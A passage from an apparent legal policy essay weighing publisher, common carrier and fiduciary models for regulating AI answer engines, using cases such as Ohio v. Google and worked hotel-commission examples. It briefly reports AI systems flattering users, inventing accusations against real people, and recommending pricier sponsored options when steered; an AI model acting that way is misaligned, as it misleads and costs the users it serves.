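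The same rule makes praise less legally risky than criticism. If the assistant wrongly calls the roofer excellent, the roofer will not sue, and its disappointed customers cannot sue for defamation. A rival that loses business has no defamation claim unless the answer includes a false statement about the rival. An operator that responds only to this kind of liability will therefore let its assistant praise businesses much more readily than it criticises them, which suits sellers better than buyers. Consumer protection law may cover some false praise, but it does not depend on the publisher model.

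Some operators have already blocked names or withdrawn models after false claims about people. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names. One belonged to Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had been convicted in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Another belonged to Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Blocking a name prevents the false claim, but it also stops ChatGPT from saying anything true about that person or anyone else with the same name. In November 2025, Google withdrew its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where people could try it out, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape accusation against her. Developers could still use the model elsewhere.

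These episodes do not show how often fear of liability shapes ordinary answers. An operator may also avoid accusations because it cares about accuracy or its reputation, and a user cannot tell a cautious omission from a gap in the model's knowledge. The fault standard also reduces the pressure to leave things out. Under *Walters*, an operator that takes reasonable care can make an error without being liable, and the calculation for the roofer is very different if the 5% risk of error is not a 5% risk of liability.

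Defenders of liability have two practical replies to the problem of silence. One is to make the operator liable only if it fails to correct an error after notice. In the invented example, suppose the roofer complains quickly and the operator corrects the warning when only $10,000 of the loss has occurred. The operator pays nothing for the error, so it can afford to give the warning. The roofer bears the early loss, an expected $500 per warning, compared with savings of $285,000 for users. A correction can also leave users with more information. Google's revised overview in the Munich case told users that there were two businesses and not to confuse one with the other.

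A service that becomes liable on notice has an incentive to remove whatever someone complains about, true or false. The court in *Zeran v. America Online* used this problem to explain why Section 230 should protect services even after a complaint. The Munich court's approach strengthens the incentive, because it makes the operator prove damaging claims and gives anonymous reviews no weight as proof. A company with hundreds of justified bad reviews might force the assistant to drop the subject. A drafter could reduce the risk by requiring the complainant to state what is wrong and supply some evidence, as the doctor in Aachen did. The drafter could also protect an operator that keeps a claim after finding support for it in a reliable source.

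The other reply is to check each damaging claim against its sources before showing it. In the Munich case, checking whether the law firm's article contained the publisher's name would have been enough, because it did not. This test would often find errors, since Chen and Koudas found many brand mentions by ChatGPT that they could not trace to a cited page. It would not have been enough for the doctor in Aachen, because the system needed to notice that a page was about a different professor. Checking claims against sources also does not help when the source itself is wrong.

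Checking also does not solve the problem of silence if the operator is still liable for every error the check misses. If the check catches four out of five false warnings, the risk in the roofer example falls from 5% to 1% and the expected cost from $5,000 to $1,000, which is still five times the $200 that the operator earns. A rule that protects operators who check first and correct promptly after notice would remove most of the remaining cost and make warnings affordable, but it would not require the assistant to give them. A user who loses a deposit because the assistant said nothing about the roofer has no false statement to report, and usually never learns that the assistant had found the warning signs.

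## Applying the common carrier model: a duty to treat sources equally

Unlike a publisher, a common carrier must justify turning a customer away, so the model appeals to companies and politicians who believe a search engine or AI assistant is hiding them. American courts have so far refused to apply it to search results, and most of their reasons apply even more strongly to a written answer. The model works better for the services an answer engine depends on, such as the search index and the button on a phone that opens an assistant.

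### How the duty reached telephones

In 1348 an English court heard a claim against a ferryman who had overloaded his boat and lost a customer's mare. By the seventeenth century, innkeepers, farriers and carriers of goods also had duties to the public. An Ohio court recounted this history in a 2026 ruling, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Isn't a Common Carrier, Ohio Court of Appeals Rules* reproduces at length. Three features came to define a common carrier. It delivers other people's goods or messages unaltered. It offers the service to everyone instead of choosing customers individually. It charges reasonable rates and does not favour one customer over another without good cause.

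In *Munn v. Illinois* (1876), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed legislatures to go further. Illinois had capped storage charges at Chicago's grain warehouses. The warehouses did not carry the grain, but they collected a toll on every bushel that passed through. The Court held that owners who devote their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept regulation. Congress regulated the railroads in 1887 and extended similar duties to telegraph and telephone companies in 1910 and 1934.

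Telephone service has all three features. Ohio's definition of a common carrier comes from a 1921 dispute between telephone companies, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon. The definition requires a carrier to serve the public impartially "to the limit of its capacity". That limit matters a great deal when an answer has room for only a few sources.

### The case for extending it to platforms

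The best-known argument for treating internet companies as carriers came from Justice Thomas (2021), in *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Inst. at Columbia Univ*. Donald Trump had blocked critics from his Twitter account while he was president, and Twitter later removed Trump. Thomas agreed that the suit over the blocking was moot, but observed that Twitter had far more control over who could speak there than Trump did. He suggested that two old doctrines, common carriage and the law of public accommodations, might limit that control. The second covers businesses such as theatres that serve the public without carrying anything.

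Thomas based his comparison with common carriers on the long practice of regulating transport and communications networks. Telegraph companies, for example, had to serve all customers alike. He found a test based on a business's importance unhelpful because it would fit almost any business. He thought the comparison was clearest for companies that dominate their markets, and mentioned Google's 90% share of search. He did not think the existence of alternatives settled the matter, since a traveller could in theory swim across a river instead of paying to use the bridge. No other justice joined his opinion, and it does not bind any court.

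This bottleneck argument is stronger against Google than against ChatGPT, because users can open a rival chatbot in seconds. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, relies less on market share in its *Amicus Brief Urges Ohio Court of Appeals to Uphold State’s Authority* (2025). It argues that for more than three centuries courts and legislatures have been able to impose the duty on companies that dedicate their services to public use.

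In *Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?*, Volokh (2021) makes a narrower proposal. FedEx may not refuse to ship an extremist publisher's books, and Verizon may not cancel the Ku Klux Klan's phone number because of its views. Volokh approves of these rules because a large company could otherwise tip a close election by refusing to carry one side's messages. He argues that the Constitution would probably allow the same duty for a social media platform's hosting, meaning the delivery of posts to people who have chosen to visit a page or follow an account.

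Volokh also suggests that Congress could let platforms choose, for each function, whether the law treats them like a bookshop or like a telephone company. A telephone company has to carry every opinion, but it is not liable even if it knows that a customer's answering machine plays a libellous message.

Volokh does not extend the duty to recommendations. When a platform suggests posts from accounts that a user does not follow, he regards the selection as the platform's own speech, which the government may not dictate. An assistant makes a similar recommendation when it chooses which pages to cite. Opening a page at a web address the user provides looks much more like hosting. On Volokh's reasoning, a law might be able to stop the assistant from refusing to open the page because of its politics, but no law could make the assistant cite the page in an answer.

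### The case against

Christopher Yoo, another law professor, reviewed the same history in *The First Amendment, Common Carriers, and Public Accommodations* (2021). He concluded that a business is a carrier if it holds itself out as serving everyone, but not if it has kept editorial discretion over whom to serve. On this view, a legislature cannot remove a company's discretion merely by calling it a carrier. Volokh responds to such arguments that a carrier cannot escape its duties by announcing that it would like to exclude some people. He thinks carriers differ from other businesses because they do not routinely make individual decisions about whom to serve, and that social media platforms make such decisions about only a tiny fraction of posts. An answer engine does not meet even this looser test, because it decides which pages to use for every question.

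Goldman (2022), in *Is Google’s Search Engine a “Common Carrier”?*, questions whom a search engine would be carrying for, since Google serves both people who search and websites that want visitors. A guaranteed place in the results benefits a website but may not benefit the person searching. Goldman also distinguishes hosting from promotion. The shopping mall in *PruneYard* had to admit people with pamphlets, but it did not have to give them the best spot. His other example, *Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, is weaker support for this distinction, because the statute in that case required law schools to give military recruiters access as good as other employers received.

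The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, filed a brief against Ohio's attempt to regulate Google. *Ohio v. Google* (Berry, Xenos and Lockshaw, 2025), a summary of the brief, contrasts a telegram service, which takes a message from one point to another, with Google, which makes a new page for each user and each search. It warns that a state with the power to make search results neutral could also redesign comparison sites, news feeds and "AI-driven retrieval systems."

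### Ohio v. Google

Ohio's attorney general, Dave Yost, sued Google on 8 June 2021, making Ohio the first state to ask a court to declare a search engine a common carrier. In the Ohio Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2021), Yost took Google's dominance of search as given and attacked its self-preferencing. He alleged that Google put services such as Google Flights and Google Shopping above ordinary results, in attractive formats that it did not offer competitors. He also cited a study in which about 65% of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click to another company's website. Google disputed the study's method, partly because some people search only for a weather forecast or a currency conversion, according to MediaPost's *Ohio Appeals Court Sides With Google In Battle Over Search Results*.

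Under the complaint's test for self-preferencing, Google would breach its duty if it displayed one of its services higher than an algorithm not programmed to favour Google would have placed it. The same test could apply to an assistant that recommends its operator's travel service. But such a neutral algorithm may not exist, in which case someone has to build it or estimate what it would have done.

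Yost wanted competitors to be able to buy special placement, and did not ask the court to ban it. If Google displayed Google Flights in a box on the results page, Expedia and Orbitz would have the right to buy similar boxes at the price Google charged its own division. An equivalent rule for AI answers would let every travel company pay for a recommendation. Sellers would have equal rights, but users who wanted independent advice would be worse off than if nobody could pay.

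On 24 May 2022 Judge James Schuck dismissed the claim that Google was a public utility but let the common carrier claim continue. According to the journalist Nick Evans, Google had argued that its search engine has to "discriminate" between sources to work. Schuck thought that Google's stated mission of making the world's information universally accessible could count as an offer to serve the public. He accepted for the time being that Google carried information, and that users' data might count as payment for the service. He also thought that an order against self-preferencing would face intermediate scrutiny, as in *Turner*, and might survive if it promoted competition.

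Three years later, on 15 August 2025, Schuck ruled for Google without a trial. His decision, quoted at length in Goldman's *Google Search Isn’t a “Common Carrier” (DUH)*, held that internet providers, rather than Google, carry the user's query to Google and the results page back, as Ohio conceded. Google creates a new results page for each search. It also does not serve websites indiscriminately, since it chooses which pages to crawl, index and display and does not guarantee that it will crawl any of them.

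Yost appealed. At a hearing in April 2026, Presiding Judge Andrew King asked whether a win for Ohio could also open ChatGPT and Gemini to regulation, because they seemed to make similar decisions about content, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ohio’s Bid to Regulate Google Faces State Appeals Court Pushback* (2026). On 8 June 2026, five years after Ohio sued, King and two colleagues ruled unanimously for Google.

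King's main reason was that a carrier delivers other people's property unaltered, whereas Google makes something new. Even if Google had a duty to transmit the user's query faithfully, Ohio was complaining about the results page, which Google had assembled from its own index using its own judgments of relevance and quality. "This is curation and synthesis, not carriage," King wrote. An answer engine is even further from carriage, because its model selects the sources and also writes the sentences.

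King also pointed out that there was no rate to regulate. Courts have traditionally asked whether a carrier's price is fair for the service it provides, but Google charges searchers nothing. A duty of equal treatment would therefore have to control the content and order of the results directly. Some assistants charge a subscription fee, which a court could review, but a fair fee would not determine which sources the assistant cites.

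Ohio argued that Google Search had become so important that the public interest justified regulating it, as in *Munn*. King replied that *Munn* lets a legislature regulate such a business but does not authorise a court to do so without a statute. Carrier status might also conflict with federal communications policy, which treats search engines as "information services" rather than telecommunications. Carrier status would also make Google display speech that it would otherwise exclude or rank lower, which would raise the First Amendment problem from *Tornillo* and *Moody*.

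The court still accepted that concerns about Google's dominance and viewpoint discrimination might justify "narrowly tailored legislation" to promote transparency or address demonstrable harms. Goldman, in *Google Search Isn’t a Common Carrier (duh)*, fears that state legislators will treat this as an invitation to legislate, even though the court also warned that carrier status would trigger First Amendment scrutiny. A law requiring operators to report how often they recommend their own products would fit the court's allowance for narrow legislation, but a law declaring every answer engine a common carrier would face most of the court's objections.

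An intermediate court's view of Ohio's common law does not bind other states, and the ruling did not concern a statute. Yost had left office by the time of the ruling, and Goldman guessed that the attorney general's office would not think the case worth more money.

### Claims by websites and senders

In February 2026 a federal judge in Virginia rejected a similar claim by Thomas Richards, who runs a religious website. Richards alleged that Google had demoted his site because of its links with the Vatican, and sought at least $544 million. In *Richards v. Google LLC*, Judge Urbanski (2026) held that Virginia law, like Ohio's, defines a carrier as a business that transports people or commodities. He adopted Schuck's finding that Google "creates its own product" in response to a query. He also held that Section 230 barred Richards's state-law claims because Google was arranging information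 that others had provided.

Both conclusions can be right about a page of links, because Google arranges the page and the websites supply what it links to. They are harder to reconcile when a model writes the answer. If an operator tries to avoid a carrier's duties by calling the answer its own new product, it weakens its argument under Section 230 that the information came from someone else.

The Ninth Circuit's *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) concerned email, which resembles carriage much more closely than search does. The Republican National Committee (RNC) alleged that Gmail had diverted its messages to users' spam folders for a short period each month from February to September 2022. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit in a non-precedential decision. It called the relationship between Google and a person emailing a Gmail user an "imperfect fit" for the law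 of carriers and passengers. The claim would have failed anyway, because the RNC did not use Gmail itself, and Google provides spam filtering as a service to people who do.

A website that an assistant leaves out has the same problem as the RNC. The assistant provides a service to the person who asked the question, and the website is usually not a customer. To protect websites, a legislature would therefore have to create the duty to them expressly.

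### What equal treatment would mean in one answer

Such a legislature would also have to define equal treatment. At the hearing in the RNC's case, a lawyer arguing that Google was a carrier accepted that Google could still filter out harmful material. Judge Michelle Friedland replied that spam is "kind of in the eye of the beholder", Courthouse News reported.

Suppose that someone asks an answer engine whether a supplement relieves back pain. The engine finds 40 relevant pages, of which 36 say that it does not (A) and 4 say that it does (B). The answer has room for five citations. Each of these rules treats the pages equally in some sense:

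| Rule | Citations for A and B | Does B appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among the 40 pages | 4.5 and 0.5 on average | In 43% of answers |
| Proportional, rounding B down | 5 and 0 | Never |
| Proportional, rounding B up | 4 and 1 | Always |
| Ranking by quality | Anything from 5 and 0 to 1 and 4 | Depends on how the operator measures quality |

The lottery is the closest to a carrier's duty, because every page has the same one-in-eight chance of being cited, whatever its content. But it would omit B from 57% of answers and give B two or more of the five citations in about 7%, so two people who asked the same question could get very different impressions. It would also cite an anonymous blog as often as a clinical trial. A ferry without room for everyone can take passengers in order of arrival, but an assistant has no equivalent order for web pages.

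Proportional citation appears more stable, but B is entitled to half a citation, which has to be rounded. Rounding down removes B completely, and rounding up gives it 20% of the citations for 10% of the pages. The result also depends on which pages the engine found. With one more page supporting B, its share would be 0.61 of a citation, and ordinary rounding would include it.

Counting pages also assumes that each one is independent. If 31 of the 36 pages for A repeated the same press release, A would have only six separate sources to B's four, and the proportional split would be three citations to two. A supplement company could also exploit the rule by publishing more pages, so the operator would need to decide which pages were duplicates and which were spam.

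Ranking by quality would serve the user best if the ranking were good. The four pages for B could take four of the five places if they reported the only careful trials, and might deserve none if they were advertisements. But somebody has to define quality. If the operator defines it, the operator keeps the discretion that the carrier model was supposed to remove. If the state defines it, the state is deciding which medical claims people will see, which raises constitutional problems.

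Even a perfect rule for citations would not settle how the model summarises the sources. If it cites four sources that doubt a supplement works and one that supports it, the model could still write that the supplement does not work, that most sources doubt it, or that experts disagree. A telephone company never faces this choice, because it does not summarise its customers' calls.

A ban on choosing sources based on specific factors, such as payment or common ownership, is more practical and easier to defend in court. The assistant could still leave B out of the answer about back pain, but not because the operator sold a competing treatment. The rule would address self-preferencing and paid placement without guaranteeing any website a citation.

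### Equal access beneath the answer

The operator of an answer engine also depends on other companies for a model, an index of the web, permission to crawl websites and a way to reach users on their phones and browsers. These suppliers often run competing assistants. A regulator can compare the terms they offer a competitor with those they give their own service, without deciding what any answer should contain. King's objection about rates also matters less here, because businesses usually pay for such access.

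These suppliers would not necessarily be carriers under the common law, because a model that writes text for another company's app is still making something new. Even the internet providers that Schuck identified as the real carriers are not common carriers for broadband under federal law, because a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that they offer an information service. Duties at this level would therefore have to come mainly from legislation or antitrust orders.

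Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman make the broadest proposal in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They divide the industry into layers, from chips and cloud computing to models and applications, and draw on the law of railways and utilities. Under a neutrality rule, a company that sells access to its model would have to serve competing applications on the same terms as its own. They also propose structural separation, which would stop a company in one layer from owning businesses that compete with its customers in another.

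A neutrality rule might have affected a dispute in June 2025, when Anthropic sharply reduced the access to its Claude models that it sold to Windsurf, a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. A carrier could not turn a customer away because a competitor was about to buy it. A neutrality rule would still have to let model companies refuse dangerous uses. Carriers already have some responsibility for what they transport. Volokh notes that in 2013 UPS agreed to forfeit $40 million it had received for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. A model company could likewise keep its ban on cyberattacks if it also applied the ban to its own applications.

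The search index is harder to replace than a model, because several companies sell capable models but few maintain an index of most of the web. Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, testified in the federal government's antitrust case against Google in April 2025 that Google had refused OpenAI's request for access to its search technology. The final judgment in that case, dated 5 December 2025, imposes duties on Google similar to a carrier's. Google must share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors and supply them with search results for a limited period. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

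The judgment also covers defaults. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, largely to be the default search engine in Apple's Safari browser. Google can still pay for defaults, but it cannot sign exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, and each default agreement can last at most a year. Srinivasan points out that the remedies do not address how an assistant constructs its answers or displays its sources.

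Srinivasan also proposes that users be able to reassign the button or wake word to another assistant quickly, and that assistant providers be able to buy access to indexes and important datasets on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Regulators would publish figures on how many device agreements are non-exclusive, how many assistants have received access to data and how often answers credit their sources. The rule for the button is the closest match to traditional carriage in any of these proposals, because the phone would pass the user's words unaltered to the chosen assistant, much as a switchboard operator connects a call.

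A duty of equal treatment could also apply to publishers, which decide which crawlers to admit. In July 2024, users found that recent Reddit posts no longer appeared in Bing and several other search engines but still appeared in Google, which pays to license Reddit's content. Reddit denied that the licensing deal was the reason and said that some companies would not make commitments about how they used its content. A duty to admit every crawler on equal terms would help new answer engines but restrict publishers' right to choose their licensees. Publishers may also have no practical choice but to admit a dominant crawler. Britain's order on publishers' control over AI use addresses this by regulating the terms on which Google takes their content, but Google still chooses which sources to use in an answer.

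Equal access of this kind would help competing assistants more directly than it would help websites. An assistant with full access to Google's index would still cite only a few of the pages it read. More competition might give a website that one assistant omits a better chance of appearing in another's answers, but no website would have a right to appear in a particular answer.

A ban on self-preferencing goes further, because it affects what the assistant recommends. The US Federal Trade Commission investigated alleged bias in Google's search results and closed the case in 2013 without imposing a general duty of neutrality. Srinivasan argues that the agency's broader 2022 reading of its powers would support requiring assistants to credit their sources, which would discourage undisclosed self-preferencing. The European Union already bans self-preferencing by the largest search engines.

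The ban is easiest to apply when the operator's product and its rivals do the same job. If a user asks for the cheapest flight and the assistant recommends the operator's booking site although a competitor displays a lower fare, a regulator can use the fares to judge the recommendation. An assistant that opens its operator's map inside the answer is much harder to judge, because the user may prefer that to a link and a competitor's map might not work as well there. The structural separation that Narechania and Sitaraman propose would avoid such disputes, because the operator would not own a booking site or map to favour. But users would lose some of the convenience of getting the assistant and these services from one company.

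## Applying the fiduciary model: loyalty to the user who asks

When an assistant steers someone to a worse deal, defamation law usually gives that person no claim, and a rule requiring equal treatment of websites helps little. The fiduciary model protects the user directly, and would sometimes require the operator to tell the user things that a publisher is allowed to leave out. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, notes that fiduciary duty does not currently extend to conversational AI, so a legislature would have to create the duty or a court would have to extend existing law.

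### When the law demands loyalty

The law imposes fiduciary duties when one person relies on another, gives them discretion over something important and cannot easily tell whether they are abusing it. Some relationships, such as those between lawyers and clients, are always fiduciary. In other cases, courts look at whether one party accepted the other's trust. They rarely find a fiduciary duty in ordinary sales, such as when a car dealer recommends a car to a buyer.

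People who act on someone else's behalf, whom the law calls agents, also owe fiduciary duties. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes what loyalty forbids them to do under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. An agent may not take a material benefit from a transaction carried out for the client, support the other side in it, or compete with the client. The agent also may not use the client's confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's. The client can consent to any of these, but only after the agent discloses the important facts, and only for a specific transaction or a foreseeable type of transaction.

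The duty of care requires agents to show the competence normal in similar work, so an honest mistake is not automatically a breach. Agents must also pass on facts they know the client would want. A travel agent who knows that a hotel's pool has closed must tell a client who is choosing the hotel for its pool.

Someone who asks ChatGPT where to stay in Lisbon fits much of this description. The user relies on the answer, lets the model choose the criteria and never sees most of the pages it read. But under OpenAI's terms of use, users should not treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and anyone can check a hotel's price in a minute. A court might find a fiduciary relationship if a user has discussed their health and debts with an assistant for months, but not if a new user asks a single question.

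Another obstacle is that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, so the program cannot at present be an agent. Kolt therefore uses agency law to analyse the problems that AI agents create, without claiming that it already binds them. Erickson avoids the obstacle by placing the duty of loyalty on the companies that design and deploy the assistant, since a company can owe such a duty.

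### From search engines to assistants

The idea that a company owes loyalty to the person searching is older than chatbots. In *Speech Engines* (2014), the law professor James Grimmelmann described two rival theories of search. In one, a search engine is a conduit that should treat websites evenly; in the other, it is an editor that may rank them as it likes. Grimmelmann objected that both theories focus on the speakers and neglect the user. He proposed treating the search engine as an adviser that helps users find what they are looking for.

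Grimmelmann did not want courts to decide which ranking is best, because relevance depends on what a particular user wants. They could still ask whether the search engine had given its honest judgement. On this view, calling a ranking an opinion, as the court did in Search King's suit, does not settle whether the search engine is liable, because an adviser's opinion may be mistaken but must be sincere. A language model has no sincere opinion for a court to discover, but its operator may have records of how its systems scored the options. If those systems scored one hotel highest and the answer recommended another that pays the operator commission, the difference would be evidence of disloyalty.

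Jack Balkin, another law professor, started from personal data instead of rankings. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that online companies, like doctors and lawyers, learn things about people that could be used against them. In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) explains that Balkin would give such companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty over information they obtain through a relationship of trust. These duties would be narrower than a doctor's and would allow advertising. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain wrote in a 2016 *Atlantic* article that loyalty would, for example, bar Google Maps from choosing a driver's "best" route because it passes a pancake restaurant that paid Google $20.

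Abiri would extend Balkin's fiduciary duties to generative AI because it can tailor its output to a user's personal information and way of talking. But Balkin designed these duties to change how companies treat their users overall, not to target particular practices such as content moderation. They would clearly restrict an assistant that used someone's medical history to sell them a supplement, but it is less clear whether they would restrict one that gave a biased recommendation to a user it knew nothing about.

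Later proposals cover the recommendation itself. *AI Loyalty* (2020), by Anthony Aguirre and three co-authors, calls an AI system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, disclose those that remain and put users first. Buyers could then compare products by their degree of loyalty, and companies could compete on it without any new law. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman, sets out a procedure for designing and auditing loyal systems. A designer first studies the setting, identifies whom the system serves and works out what is in their interests, and only then builds in loyalty and care. Identifying whom the system serves matters a good deal for assistants, because a hotel chain's website chatbot works for the chain, as its users probably know, while a general assistant presents itself as working for whoever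 is typing.

Kolt considers assistants that also take actions, such as booking a room. Nobody can write instructions that anticipate every way an agent might go wrong, and a general duty of loyalty means users don't have to try. Kolt also adapts a presumption of disloyalty from the privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog. The operator can rebut it by explaining how the action promoted the user's interests. This presumption would help users considerably, because the operator holds nearly all the evidence.

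Erickson argues that a company takes on an adviser's duties when it designs its assistant to seem attentive and understanding, so that people treat it as an adviser. This explains why a chatbot's operator might owe users more than a search engine's operator. But it would make a poor legal test, because a company could avoid the duty by making its assistant less friendly while still selling its recommendations. A drafter worried about biased advice would do better to apply the duty to any personal recommendation, whatever its tone.

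### Khan and Pozen's objections

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), starting with company law. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware, as many large American technology companies are, already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns most of its revenue from targeted advertising that works against users, its directors cannot be fully loyal to both shareholders and users. Doctors also face financial temptations, but their income does not usually depend on selling access to their patients.

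Khan and Pozen also found the duties vague. They saw little that would change if loyalty permits targeted advertising, but if loyalty forbids it, the companies would need a new business model, which Balkin had not demanded. They also feared that describing dominant companies as trusted advisers would make their power look legitimate and distract lawmakers from reducing it. This fear was more plausible because Balkin and Zittrain had proposed protecting companies from stricter state laws if they accepted the duties.

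Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, so they do not wrong shareholders by obeying a statute that requires loyalty to users, just as they do not by obeying pollution limits. He answered the charge of vagueness by noting that fiduciary duties have always depended on the relationship, and that courts and regulators work out the details. He also presented the model as an addition to competition law. Abiri confirms that Balkin supports stronger competition, networks that work with one another and limits on combining social media with digital advertising.

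Balkin is legally right about shareholders, but the managers of an advertising company would still have strong reasons to read the duty narrowly. Being public benefit corporations does not remove this problem for OpenAI and Anthropic. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

The vagueness objection is weaker for an assistant than for Facebook. A person scrolling through a feed has no definite goal to measure loyalty against, but a person who asks for a quiet hotel under €120 has stated one. The worry about entrenchment is at least as strong for an assistant. A large operator can pay for compliance staff and support its assistant with income from other products, while a small one that depends on commissions might have to close.

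### What a loyal assistant says and leaves out

A duty of loyalty rules out paid recommendations unless the user has agreed to the arrangement. It also restricts self-preferencing, though an operator could still recommend its own map or booking site if that was the best choice for the user. Erickson would also require a warning about less obvious conflicts. If a user asks about small-business loans, a platform that receives funding from payday lenders would have to disclose it. If someone asks Grok about Elon Musk, whose company makes it, Grok could remind them that it is unlikely to be neutral. If a conflict is serious enough, the assistant could decline to answer and explain why.

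Flattery is another form of disloyalty when it benefits the operator. Users like agreement, so an operator that wants them to return has a reason to make its assistant agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A lawyer can similarly please a client for a while by saying that a hopeless case is strong. Erickson would let an operator pursue engagement only as far as it serves the user, which would sometimes mean admitting uncertainty or telling users they are mistaken.

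An assistant can act in users' interests without deciding for them. On Erickson's account, it could answer a question about vaping and mention the risks, or suggest a helpline to someone who shows clear signs of a gambling problem. Whether it should refuse depends on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects other people. These are sensible factors for a designer, but they would give a court much less guidance than a rule about commissions would.

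The fiduciary model differs most from the publisher model in its treatment of omissions. In the earlier example of a roofer who disappears with deposits, an operator with a publisher's duties could avoid trouble by keeping quiet. A fiduciary that had found the warning signs would have to mention them, because no reasonable customer would want to pay a deposit without knowing. The operator therefore faces claims from the customer if it stays silent and from the roofer if the warning is false. American defamation law could ease this conflict, since it often protects an honest warning to someone with an important interest in hearing it, especially if the speaker had a legal duty to give it. A statute could state expressly that this protection covers assistants.

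The duty to disclose covers only what matters to the user's decision. An assistant that read 26 pages about internet providers would not have to report on every page. It would breach its duty of loyalty if it left out a cheaper and equally good provider because another one paid, and it might breach its duty of care if it missed that provider through carelessness. The omitted provider would have no claim in either case.

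Loyalty to one user also does not protect public debate. Suppose a voter asks for the best arguments for a party they already support. A loyal assistant could supply them, as a lawyer argues one side of a case, and could give the opposite arguments to the voter's neighbour. Both would get what they asked for without learning much about the other's reasons. Abiri expects personalised AI to produce narrower echo chambers than social media has, and a duty to serve each user could be used to justify that personalisation. An assistant that looked after the voter's long-term interests might add the main objections, but somebody would have to decide that hearing them is good for the voter.

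To address harm to others, Kolt asks that AI agents be loyal to broader social values as well as to their users. This would let an assistant refuse to help a user cheat a third party. It also brings back the problem that fiduciary law exists to solve, because an adviser who serves several interests can always justify disappointing the client by citing one of the others. A drafter could avoid this by putting duties to the public in separate rules with defined limits and reserving loyalty for the user.

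### Two hotels and a commission

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a hotel, and two would suit the user equally well. One costs €100 and the other €110. The more expensive hotel pays the operator a 15% commission on each booking, which is €16.50, and the cheaper one pays nothing. If the assistant recommends the more expensive hotel and the user books it, the user pays €10 more and the operator gains €16.50. The more expensive hotel keeps €93.50, and the cheaper one loses a €100 booking. The gains and losses add up to zero, so the recommendation only transfers money among the four parties.

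Models readily make such recommendations if an operator asks them to. When Wu and colleagues gently steered 23 leading models towards a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, most recommended it, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). That paper also found that a user's short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This helps users who know about it, but a user who does not suspect a conflict has no reason to ask for a table.

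A legislator could ban the conflict. The result depends on how the ban treats commissions:

| Arrangement | Operator earns from cheaper hotel | Operator earns from dearer hotel | User's final cost, cheaper and dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the dearer hotel pays 15% | €0 | €16.50 | €100 and €110 |
| Both hotels pay 15% | €15 | €16.50 | €100 and €110 |
| Both hotels pay a flat €15 | €15 | €15 | €100 and €110 |
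| The dearer hotel pays 15%, and the operator passes it on to the user | €0 | €0 | €100 and €93.50 |

If both hotels must pay the same percentage, the operator still earns more from the more expensive one, but the difference falls from €16.50 to €1.50. A flat fee removes the difference, though the operator still earns nothing from recommending a hotel that refuses to pay or from telling the user to stay with a friend. If the operator must pass the commission on to the user, the more expensive hotel becomes the better deal for the user, and the assistant can honestly recommend it. This resembles the ordinary rule that agents must hand over any profits they make from the client's business unless the client consented to them.

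The alternative is to allow the commission if the user knows about it and agrees. A "sponsored" label would not be enough for a fiduciary. The assistant would have to explain that it earns €16.50 if the user picks the more expensive hotel, and that an equally good one costs €10 less. Few users would then choose the more expensive hotel, so full disclosure would often have the same effect as a ban. A sentence about possible commissions in the terms of service would cost the operator much less, but it would give the user almost no information about this choice.

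Weaker disclosure may change little. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites research by Tang and colleagues in which users could fail to recognise sponsored recommendations in a chatbot's replies even when a disclosure was present. Suppose 1,000 users ask about the hotels, and a label leads 40% of them to find and book the cheaper one. The other 600 lose €6,000 in total, and the operator collects €9,900, whereas it would have earned nothing from an honest recommendation.

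Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were higher. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A language model has no conscience that disclosure could ease, but the managers who set its rules might feel freer to sell recommendations once they had labeled them.

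A ban also has a drawback, because commissions and advertising pay for free assistants. *Monetizing Intelligence* models a platform that sells several subscription tiers and faces a cap on advertising. A tighter cap reduces the damage ads do to answers, but it also gives the platform less reason to invest in the quality of ad-supported tiers. The platform can then offer paying users less too, because the free version is a poorer alternative. The model shows how these effects interact but does not measure their size for any real assistant.

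A ban is the better rule for payments that could change the recommendation itself. The user cannot see the alternative that the assistant left out, so disclosing the payment does little to help them. Disclosure has a better chance of working for an ad that appears separately from the answer, since the user still gets the honest recommendation and can compare it with the ad.

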